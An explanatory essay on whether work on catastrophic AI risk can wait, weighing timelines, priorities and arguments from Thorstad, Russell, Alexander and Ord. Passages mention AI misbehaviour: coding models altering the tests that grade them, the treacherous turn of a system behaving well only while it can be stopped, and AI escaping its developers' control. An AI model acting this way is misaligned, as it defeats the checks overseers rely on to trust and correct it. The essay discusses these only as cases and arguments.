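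| | Disease | Disaster, small field | Disaster, crowded field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 million a year | 20 million | 20 million |
| Present spending | $1 billion a year | $100 million a year | $2 billion a year |
| What $10 million adds | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Share of the problem it removes | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Expected lives saved | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

When few people work on the disaster, working on it is ten times as valuable as the alternative, even though the disaster is unlikely and far off. When the field already has $2 billion a year, working on it is only half as valuable as the alternative. The same would be true if the field stayed small but its work were one-twentieth as effective as she assumed.

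The main weakness of the case for prioritising AI risk is that extra work on it may achieve little. Researchers can measure how many deaths malaria nets prevent by giving nets to some villages before others, but they have no way to measure how far a research grant reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of twenty in either direction. Neglectedness is a reason to favour AI risk over climate change, on which the world spends more than a trillion dollars a year. But a field can be neglected because nobody knows what to do in it, and then extra money will achieve little.

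The twenty-year delay matters only if the donor can wait. If $10 million would buy the same protection ten years from now as it does today, she could fund work on the disease now and protection against the disaster later. Someone who puts AI risk second for this reason is relying on a judgement about how long preparation will take.

### Does preventing extinction outweigh everything else?

Some advocates think such close comparisons are unnecessary. *Longtermists* hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. Many of them argue that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than any work on poverty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives.

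David Thorstad, another philosopher, disputes this in *High risk, low reward* without questioning the value of future people. He starts with a simple model in which each century of human life has value v and carries the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and if r is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

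Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, that century and the expected future after it are together worth v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv, so the level of risk cancels out. Reducing the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also means that humanity will probably die out from something else soon afterwards. A tenth of a century of human life is still worth a great deal. But a one-in-a-trillion reduction is worth only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

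Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. By Thorstad's formula, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, it is worth only 0.4 of a century. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do all she can to survive, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time she has.

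Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall soon, and finds them all too weak: humanity will become wiser, richer societies will spend more on safety, and people will settle other planets. Settlements on Mars, for example, would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a superintelligent machine that had already taken over Earth. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period, saying it raises questions too difficult for one paper.

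His critics focus on that omission. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks that continue as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from *transition risks*, which people face once. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, the danger from it may not persist. Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on catastrophic risk, argued in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero* that the extinction rate would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. He expected that cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and that AI with human goals would block AI without them.

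Another critic, in the discussion under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questioned the constant rate itself. If forecasters expect a basketball team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the most likely explanation is that the team was better than they thought, not that it kept getting lucky. Similarly, a civilisation that has survived 79 centuries probably did not face a 10% risk in each of them.

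These replies matter even without confidence that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk per century falls to 0.1% after two centuries, and otherwise stays at 20% forever. The average value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times what the simple model gives, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. But a large part of the longtermist case then depends on a prediction about AI's benefits that is at least as speculative as the predictions about its dangers.

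*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a published estimate for biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and accidental epidemics. Under the estimate's most favourable assumptions, a $250 billion programme would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. The estimate left out other ways humanity might die out. If the total risk is 20% a century and the programme affects only this century, Thorstad calculates a cost of $250 to $1,000 per year of life saved, against about $100 for the best global health charities. He also notes that birth rates are falling. If they settle at about 1.66 children per woman, demographers project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, while longtermists often write of quadrillions. Both projections span so many centuries that they deserve little confidence.

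Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley make that case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They also argue that governments should not rely on longtermism, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. They combine published estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade. An average American's chance of dying in such a disaster within a decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

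The AI figure is the largest of the three and, as Shulman and Thornley say, the most speculative. Without AI, their arithmetic still gives about 0.45% per decade. They also concede that the worst of the AI risk may be more than a decade away, in which case their figure for this decade is too high. Their case therefore also supports spending more on pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't show that AI should come first.

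### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms?

Mollick and the editors of Nature rely on the factual claim that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists accuse technology leaders, and the reporters who give them a platform, of diverting attention in this way.

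Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

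Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount, which could have been chance, in the third. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

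In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop.

The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying, "Public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But participants read five headlines once, not months of coverage, and they could raise one rating without lowering another. The experiments did not observe anyone who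 has to choose between problems, such as a minister with one bill to introduce, a foundation with a fixed budget or an editor with one front page.

The evidence from legislation mostly suggests that concern about catastrophic AI risk does not crowd out action on present harms. In the month before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including laws against sexually explicit deepfakes. The EU's AI Act covers both discrimination in hiring and loss of control. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent, and it had passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk.

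Money has gone to work on both present harms and extinction risk. On the day the British summit opened in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would give more than $200 million for AI work on matters such as democracy and workers' rights. This shows only that both kinds of funding can grow together, since the foundations might have given more or less if nobody had been talking about extinction.

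The clearest case of crowding out is in Britain. The government set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit, and the institute at first studied AI's effects on society as well as extreme risks. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the change had as much to do with crime and national security as with the risk of extinction.

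A fair test of the effect on news coverage would compare how much outlets published on fraud, bias and jobs before and after a burst of extinction stories. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes, but that does not show what other coverage it replaced. Mollick could still be right about the autumn of 2026, when warnings of extinction filled the news for weeks.

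Talk of extinction may also fail to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), of the Seismic Foundation and other organisations, argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They report that concern rises more when messages focus on lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Someone who cares only about catastrophe may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

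### Measures that serve both aims

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Some measures do serve both aims. If the law makes a company pay for harm its AI agents cause, the company has a reason to prevent both small frauds and large cyberattacks. Requiring companies to report incidents helps regulators deal with both biased benefits systems and agents that escape their tests. Checking orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to create a dangerous virus with or without AI's help, so it also serves people who consider pandemics more urgent than AI.

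Other measures serve only one aim. A label on AI-generated pictures may help against deepfakes but would do nothing to stop a system from escaping its developer's control. The two aims also conflict over some measures. Researchers who look for discrimination in models want to download and examine them freely, while people who fear engineered pandemics want to restrict access to the most capable ones.

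## Why "not yet" and "other problems first" are said together

A government that can afford only one new programme this decade has good reason to ask how soon each danger will arrive. If its advisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 1% rather than 10%, a disease that is killing people this year probably deserves the money. "Not yet" is then a premise in the argument for "other problems first". The argument is sound as long as the work of protecting against an AI catastrophe can wait.

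The economist Robin Hanson also defends that last assumption. According to AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and money spent now could not go to anything else. Like Etzioni, he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and like Littman, he thought useful preventive work usually starts from actual designs.

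Some people who want more safety work accept this argument if the timeline is long enough. Vael Gates (2022), a Stanford researcher who interviewed AI researchers about the risks, thought waiting would probably make sense if AGI were 300 years away, with several changes of method in between. Gates pointed out that someone who worried about AI in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning.

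### When neither claim supports the other

Either claim can be true without the other. Whether people expect dangerous AI in five years or fifty, they can still rank it above or below other problems, such as malaria.

People who make both claims can also argue in a circle, moving from one claim to the other and back without defending either. For example, a speaker says dangerous AI is decades away, and a critic produces evidence that it is closer. The speaker answers that climate change matters more anyway. Asked why, he says that climate change is already happening, whereas dangerous AI is decades away.

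Someone who switches between "not yet" and "other problems first" may have two separate reasons, either of which would be enough to justify deferring concern, so switching is not always evasive. If each reason has a 60% chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But if his ranking of problems depends entirely on his forecast about AI, refuting the forecast refutes both, so the chance that at least one is right is no more than 60%.

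### How often people make both claims

No study appears to ask the same people when they expect dangerous AI, how they rank it against other problems, and whether one answer depends on the other. The closest is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which examined why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. Of 1,101 people recruited online, 342 disagreed with the statement. In their written reasons, which the researchers sorted into themes, 36% said other priorities were more important and 21.6% said AI was not yet a threat. Both themes appeared in 7.9% of answers, more than any other combination.

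But two common themes will often appear together by chance. If these two were unrelated, about 7.8% of people would still have mentioned both (0.36 × 0.216). People who said "not yet" were almost no more likely than the rest to mention other priorities.

The survey may understate the link, since people who write only a sentence or two often stop at one reason. It may also overstate how many people think of other problems unprompted, because the statement named pandemics and nuclear war. Some respondents clearly derived one claim from the other. One wrote, "I think climate change is a closer problem," and added that AI that powerful was "a ways off". Rethink Priorities also noticed that many people went straight from saying AI could not cause extinction now to saying nobody needed to worry now. They may have had further, unstated premises, such as that people could respond quickly once the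 danger appeared.

Gates's interviews are older, from February and March 2022, and were with specialists. Gates found 97 researchers by emailing people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes about when AGI might come and whether it would be dangerous. Eleven said AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, and 17 worried more about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals. Gates did not routinely ask them to rank AI against other problems, so others may have held the same view without mentioning it. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and Gates thought this had influenced the answers about other risks.

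Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 119%, and these people did not take "too far away" to mean that everybody should ignore the risk. They might have been thinking of catastrophes caused by weaker systems, because Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Or they might have thought that specialists should worry so that others don't have to.

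Field did not ask about poverty, climate change or any other competing problem, so the survey cannot show how often experts make the two claims together. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

### Distance and worry

People might also say both things because the danger feels remote, without inferring either from the other. Psychologists use the term *psychological distance* for how remote something seems in time, place or likelihood, or in whom it affects. A person who feels that a danger is remote may expect it to come later, and consider it less important, than the evidence warrants.

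Most of the evidence comes from research on climate change. Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and reported in 2012 that those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. This finding is a correlation, and concern may itself make a danger seem close. In 2023 Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed the research and found that most people already saw climate change as near, and that making it seem nearer did not reliably lead them to act. The explanation is plausible for AI, but these studies don't test it.

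Another explanation is the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so more worry about one thing leaves less for others. Darrick Evensen and colleagues used the pandemic to test this. They questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that concern about climate change had not fallen. Later work by Matthew Sisco and colleagues suggested that attention is limited in this way but worry is not. In their data, people who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too.

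Hoes and Gilardi likewise found little sign in their distraction experiments that worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms. If attention is the limiting factor, a person may rank AI low because a war is on the news, as some of Gates's interviewees perhaps did, and then say "not yet" because it is the easiest reason to give. That would explain why people say the two things together, but nobody seems to have tested it.

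### Standing and money

Academic communities compete for grants, jobs and public standing. A specialist in biased algorithms may lose funding if foundations turn to extinction risk, which gives her a motive to call that risk both remote and less important than bias. But people who already think extinction is remote are more likely to specialize in biased algorithms, so she may have held the belief before she had the motive.

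The evidence that such motives shape what people say is mostly anecdotal. Yampolskiy reports that senior researchers contacted colleagues who had published a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared it would affect the field's development and funding. A member of Gates's audience suggested that money and press attention give AI researchers reasons to exaggerate what AI can do. However, Gates had been surprised by how many interviewees thought AGI would never arrive, a view that this incentive would not encourage.

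Commercial interests in delay are easier to document. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry's conflict of interest to that of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

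This explains some opposition to AI laws better than it explains why the two arguments are made together. Campaigners for light regulation can cite the race with China, as Trump does, without mentioning when AI might become a threat. Many of the people who most insist on putting present harms first, such as Mittelstadt and Wachter, are critics of the industry, and rules against those harms would cost AI companies money now.

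### The comparison with climate delay

The best-known study of arguments for waiting, *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb et al., 2020), is about global warming. It catalogues twelve arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it, and groups them into four strategies: redirecting responsibility, promoting solutions that change little, emphasising the downsides of action, and surrender (Carbon Brief, *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action*).

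All four climate arguments have close counterparts in the AI debate. People say that China will not stop if America does, that voluntary promises are enough, that rules would sacrifice too many benefits, or that nobody can stop AI anyway. "Not yet" fits less well, because people who say it dispute that the danger is near, while the climate arguments are mostly about who should act and how. "Other problems first" fits better, since a person can accept that climate change is happening and still say that poor countries need cheap energy more.

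The evidence also differs, because scientists have measured warming for decades and know that burning less fossil fuel would slow it, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or shown which precautions would prevent one. Yampolskiy, who makes the comparison himself, grants that the evidence for danger from future superintelligence is weaker than for danger from existing systems. The companies have also behaved differently. By his account, oil companies rejected public concern although they knew better, while the heads of several AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

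Even in climate politics, calling something an argument for delay does not show that it is wrong or insincere. The climate researchers say that all twelve arguments contain "a grain of truth". *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) points out that interest groups may use such arguments to play down the need for action, while citizens may use them to express legitimate concerns. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) says that advocates of action can also cause delay, for example by insisting on transformation and excluding smaller steps. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by opposing incident reporting on the grounds that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be enough.

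### The interests of people who raise the alarm

People who warn about AI catastrophe have interests too. Safety researchers depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and would lose money and standing if the donors decided it was a century away. Companies may gain if the warnings make their products look powerful or, as Ng charges, lead to rules that keep out smaller rivals.

Much of the research on sceptics also comes from people who disagree with them. Rethink Priorities looked for lessons about communicating AI risk, and Gates often argued back during the interviews. A fellowship in AI safety supported Field's survey and supplied most of the safety researchers who took it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from real disagreement. But the correlation between knowing one of the literature's central ideas and thinking the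 risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with that idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are not worried also have little reason to learn the vocabulary.

Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey of arguments against worrying about AI shows the problem more clearly. They sort the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they treat each one as a mistake before examining it. They put "not yet" under "Crux of Time Illusion" and "other problems first" under "Something Else Takes Priority". The separate headings hide the valid argument from one claim to the other, though they do allow each claim its own answer. Yampolskiy's own 2021 survey listed both as objections about priorities, which makes the connection easier to see.

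They reply that the ranking rests on a "false appearance of scarcity", because society need not choose between AI safety and other problems. That is fair for measures that serve several aims, but a researcher who spends a year on AI cannot spend the same year on malaria. They also argue that safe superintelligence might solve the other problems, and that AGI might arrive before the worst of climate change. These last two arguments assume that such AI will come fairly soon, so they will not persuade someone who ranks AI lower because they expect it to take much longer.

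Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy encourage readers to look for hidden motives on both sides. Yet they deny that AI safety could be a significant "scheme" to collect money, arguing that humanity would be better off if the problem proved easy and all its researchers lost their jobs. This doesn't remove the researchers' conflict of interest, since they would still lose their jobs in the outcome that is better for humanity.

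### Would a different timeline change the speaker's priorities?

Motives are hard to observe, so it is fairer to ask what would change the speaker's mind. Suppose she learned that dangerous AI was five years away. If she would then move money or staff towards it, her forecast affects her ranking and is worth arguing about. If she would change nothing, she has some other reason, perhaps that she thinks safety work is useless, and evidence about timelines will not change her mind. One can also keep her timeline fixed and suppose that somebody had cured malaria or ended the war. If she would still give AI nothing, those problems were not her reason for deferring it.

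The same test should apply to people who raise the alarm about AI. Someone who says AI risk must take priority because dangerous AI is close should be willing to move some resources to other problems if they learn that it is a century away. If they aren't willing, they need another argument for that priority, such as the longtermist one.

In 2017 Jeff Kaufman, the programmer who interviewed Littman, came close to putting this test to machine-learning researchers. In *Technical Distance to AGI*, he guessed that most of the people he had talked to would consider certain safety questions very important if present systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within ten years. If the chance were below 1%, he expected them to find the questions interesting but not a priority for doing good. He planned to ask them whether he was right, but had not yet done so.

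In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, Kaufman (2017) also reported that people in machine learning who thought AGI was close "generally do take it seriously". This suggests that beliefs about timelines affected priorities in that group. But this was one interviewer's impression, and people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to believe AGI is close.

To separate the two, researchers could give randomly chosen participants credible evidence for a shorter or longer timeline, check that it changed their forecasts, and then ask them to divide a fixed budget between AI, climate change and disease. Field ran the closest study to this, in which experts read one of four texts, including a vivid account of powerful AI arriving soon. Their views hardly changed, but Field did not ask them to divide a budget.

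## The view that work must start before the danger is near

Someone who would fund AI safety if dangerous AI were five years away, but not if it were a century away, has to draw a line somewhere in between. Russell argued in 2019 that the right time to worry depends on both when the problem will occur and how long a solution takes to prepare. If engineers knew that a defence against the asteroid in his example, due in 2069, would take six months to build, they could safely wait until 2068, but nobody knows that it would take so little time.

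Another of Russell's examples, from his book *Human Compatible*, has no fixed date. As Time's article *Stuart Russell* retells it, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say "we shall arrive in 30–50 years" and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Russell had published an earlier version with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in The Independent in May 2014, in which humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here. The story works because no reader takes the twenty-year range as a reason to wait. But the aliens have said they are coming, whereas Michael I. Jordan doubts that superintelligence is coming at all. The aliens will also come whatever people do, while AI becomes dangerous only if people build it, so people can gain time by building it more slowly.

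Russell had already used the argument against Oren Etzioni in 2016. Etzioni had asked leading AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell had chosen that answer himself. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni replied that both sides agreed on the need for data, and that time would tell.

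The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will eliminate any serious risk from AI. Russell replies that such a culture, when it works, consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. Pinker may be right to trust that culture, but he is then relying on some people to start this work early.

### The problems Scott Alexander would not leave until late

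Russell's argument shows that preparation can be urgent while the danger is distant, but a critic like Littman will ask what anyone could usefully prepare. Scott Alexander tried to answer in May 2015 with an essay called "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work", which readers argued over in *SSC Discussion*. He set out the case in five steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, people will eventually build human-level AI.
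2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such AI will overpower humanity, whose survival will depend on the AI's goals.
4. Research today can improve the chance of getting those goals right.
5. People should therefore probably start now, because it is unwise to wait for a clear and present need.

He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and about 50% confident in the last two. One reader thought the 95% figure was too high. If each percentage assumes that the earlier steps hold, the whole argument has about a 21% chance of being right, or about 43% if he meant 50% for the last two steps together. A 21% chance is enough to act on if extinction is at stake, but the essay's title suggests a stronger claim.

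Alexander's readers had raised much the same objection as Littman. They said that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards. Alexander answered that nobody was proposing to write code for an AI of 2075. He wanted people to understand problems that would affect many kinds of mind, and he gave three examples.

*Wireheading* takes its name from people who had electrodes implanted in the brain's reward centres and could press a button to stimulate them. Some pressed it thousands of times an hour and neglected everything else. A machine that learns by maximising a reward signal has a similar incentive to tamper with the signal. An AI built to cure cancer might set its own count of cured patients to the largest number it could store, then try to get more memory so that it could store a larger one.

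He also worried about machines that weigh every outcome by its probability. Anybody could control such a machine by threatening it with a big enough punishment, however unlikely it was to be carried out. Most people ignore such threats, but nobody can state the rule they follow precisely enough to program it.

The last example was the evil genie, which follows orders literally even when its master meant something else. A machine ordered to bring about world peace could do so by killing everyone.

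Eleven years later the list has a mixed record. Wireheading, now called *reward hacking*, has become an everyday nuisance, and coding models have been known to alter the tests meant to grade them. The genie comparison looks less apt, since language models usually grasp what people mean. Alexander had expected that clever machines might, and thought it would be harder to make them act on that understanding. The problem of enormous threats has so far had little bearing on language models. A sceptic can add that engineers would have run into reward hacking without the earlier philosophical work.

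So Alexander also needed to show that later researchers, with real machines to study, could not simply solve these problems themselves. He gave three reasons. One was the *treacherous turn*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a system that behaves well only while people are able to stop it, so that years of good results are no evidence that it is safe. Another was that AI might go from human-level to far beyond it within days or months, too fast for anyone to test what they had built. The third was that some problems take a long time to solve even if neither of these things happens. Philosophers had been thinking about Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the survey Alexander cited put human-level AI only 25 years away.

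The treacherous turn is the strongest of these reasons, because even much better machines would not help later researchers overcome it. Pascal's wager is a weaker example, because people have left it unsolved for centuries without harm, and perhaps engineers could too.

### A rule for waiting

Russell's argument can be written as a rule. Let A be the number of years until AI is dangerous enough that protection has to be in place, L the preparation time, and t the number of years people wait before they begin. P(…) stands for a probability. People who begin now finish after L years, and are late if A is less than L. People who wait finish after t + L years, and are late if A is less than t + L. Waiting is worthwhile only if

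what waiting saves > [P(A < t + L) − P(A < L)] × the loss that preparation would prevent

The part in square brackets is the added chance of being late. Waiting does damage only if dangerous AI arrives between L and t + L years from now, because any earlier even the people who began at once would be too late, and any later even those who waited would be ready.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of dangerous AI within 10 years and a 25% chance within 20. Preparation takes 10 years, and she proposes to wait 10 years before starting. Waiting would raise the chance that preparation finishes too late from 10% to 25%. If preparation would prevent £10 billion of damage, the Lords committee's threshold for a catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile only if it saves more than £1.5 billion. If preparation has only a one-in-ten chance of working, that figure falls to £150 million.

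But people usually decide to wait one year at a time, rather than ten years at once. If her 15 points are spread evenly over the second decade, each one-year delay adds only 1.5 points, which is easy to accept.

Those who argue for deferral dispute different terms of the rule. LeCun and Jordan dispute the probabilities. Someone who replaced 10% and 25% with 1% and 3% would get an added chance of 2 percentage points, and could reasonably wait even if waiting saved little. If Ng and Littman are right that early work achieves nothing, the added chance is zero even on a short timeline.

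Ng's complaint about regulation and the claim that other problems come first both concern the benefits of waiting. Thorstad disputes longtermists' estimates of the loss when they include all future generations.

Etzioni would wait for warning signs, which he calls canaries, rather than for a fixed number of years. If such warnings would give enough time in two cases out of three, the sceptic's figure falls from 15 points to 5. None of the terms in this calculation depends on whether present systems can cause a catastrophe.

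### Toby Ord's broad timelines

To use the rule, a person needs a probability for each date, and experts' forecasts differ by decades. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, argues in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that people should respond to this disagreement with a wide probability distribution that covers both short and long timelines.

Ord gives two reasons not to settle on a narrow range of years. The first is that doing so means assuming that equally informed people with other views are almost certainly wrong, although in a disagreement between equals the other person is closer to the truth about half the time. The second is that many experts are far less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all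 cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then, and a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050. Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

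Ord's own median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that such AI arrives before the spring of 2029 and a 10% chance that nobody alive today will see it. His median was the same in July, when he gave the interview summarised in Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, and he could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

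Ord gives about a 20% chance that the danger arrives within the next five years, and 50% that it arrives within the twelve years to 2038. If preparation takes five years and people wait seven before they begin, then by the rule, waiting adds 30 percentage points to the chance of being late. That is twice the sceptic's figure, even though Ord thinks the danger is probably more than a decade away.

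Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability curve. Those who are worried stress that the world could change within a few years, while calmer people reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord believes both, so he can agree with "not yet", in the sense of "probably not soon", and still want governments to do more now.

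He argues that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as normal because experts also find it credible that it won't. She is using the experts' uncertainty as a reason to plan only for the outcome she prefers.

He also doesn't think she can wait for a firmer forecast. With AI, he expects the uncertainty to last until the events happen, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible. Waiting for certainty therefore means choosing "one of the bluntest and least effective options available". A government can issue an order to shut down laboratories in an afternoon, but training inspectors or negotiating a treaty takes longer.

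Some of the delay is the time people need to have good ideas. Ord told Wiblin how the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were scrapping nuclear bombers. They sawed the planes in half on the runway and pulled the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks nobody comes up with that on the first day, and he complains that many people who call an agreement between America and China impossible to verify have thought about it for less than eight hours.

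Ord may overstate how long the uncertainty will last. He also told Wiblin that if bigger models and more computing power have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs something more than better algorithms. So a government that waited until 2035 might well learn something, but it would learn in time only if extremely powerful AI had not already arrived.

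His argument also counts against dropping everything because AI might arrive next year. A book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, the book still has 80% of its expected value. He thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may give that possibility too much weight.

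A commenter under *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed with that last part. The commenter saw a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and thought most people should concentrate on short timelines, because work aimed at an early arrival remains fairly useful if AI comes late and the reverse is less true. On that forecast, a ten-year project started today has at least an even chance of coming too late. It would be sensible to look for quicker projects, and that is still a reason not to wait.

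Another commenter objected that Ord's milestones were vague and might be reached years apart. For instance, AI could double the pace of technology long before it could take over. Ord agreed, but said he wanted to forecast the deadline by which people must have solved alignment or paused development. A milestone that is easier to measure, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast of how it relates to that deadline. His choice suits the rule, where A is also a deadline, but it will make it hard to tell later whether he was right.

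### Does the rule justify work on any remote danger?

The rule gives a reason to hurry only if a danger has some real chance of arriving between L and t + L. This answers the objection that the rule would have people prepare for everything, because a large enough loss will outweigh any saving. The sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but the chance that it does so this century is effectively zero, so waiting does no harm. The same is true of overpopulation on Mars, as Ng would expect.

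The objection is fairer when that chance is tiny and the loss is huge. Someone who counts trillions of future people in the loss can make almost any probability look like an emergency, and then resembles Alexander's machine, which obeys whoever makes the biggest threat. It helps to count only people alive today, and the case for early work on AI does not depend on counting more. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which, as Ord told Wiblin, is more than the Second World War caused. But nobody can calculate that 1% from past cases, as an insurer would. People who reject the figure are disputing the forecast, and the rule can't settle that dispute.

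### Nobody knows how long preparation takes

Although L is a guess, its value matters less than one might think for a wait of fixed length, so a critic has less reason to doubt the rule on that ground. If the sceptic's probabilities are spread evenly within each decade, a ten-year wait adds 11 points when preparation takes two years and 15 points when it takes ten. In both cases the period without protection lasts ten years, and only its starting date differs.

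L, the time protection takes, matters much more to someone who plans to wait for a warning, because a ten-year job, unlike a two-year one, probably can't be left until a sign appears. If protection takes fifty years and AI takes twenty, starting today does not help, and people would do better to slow AI down. MIRI reached roughly this conclusion in 2024.

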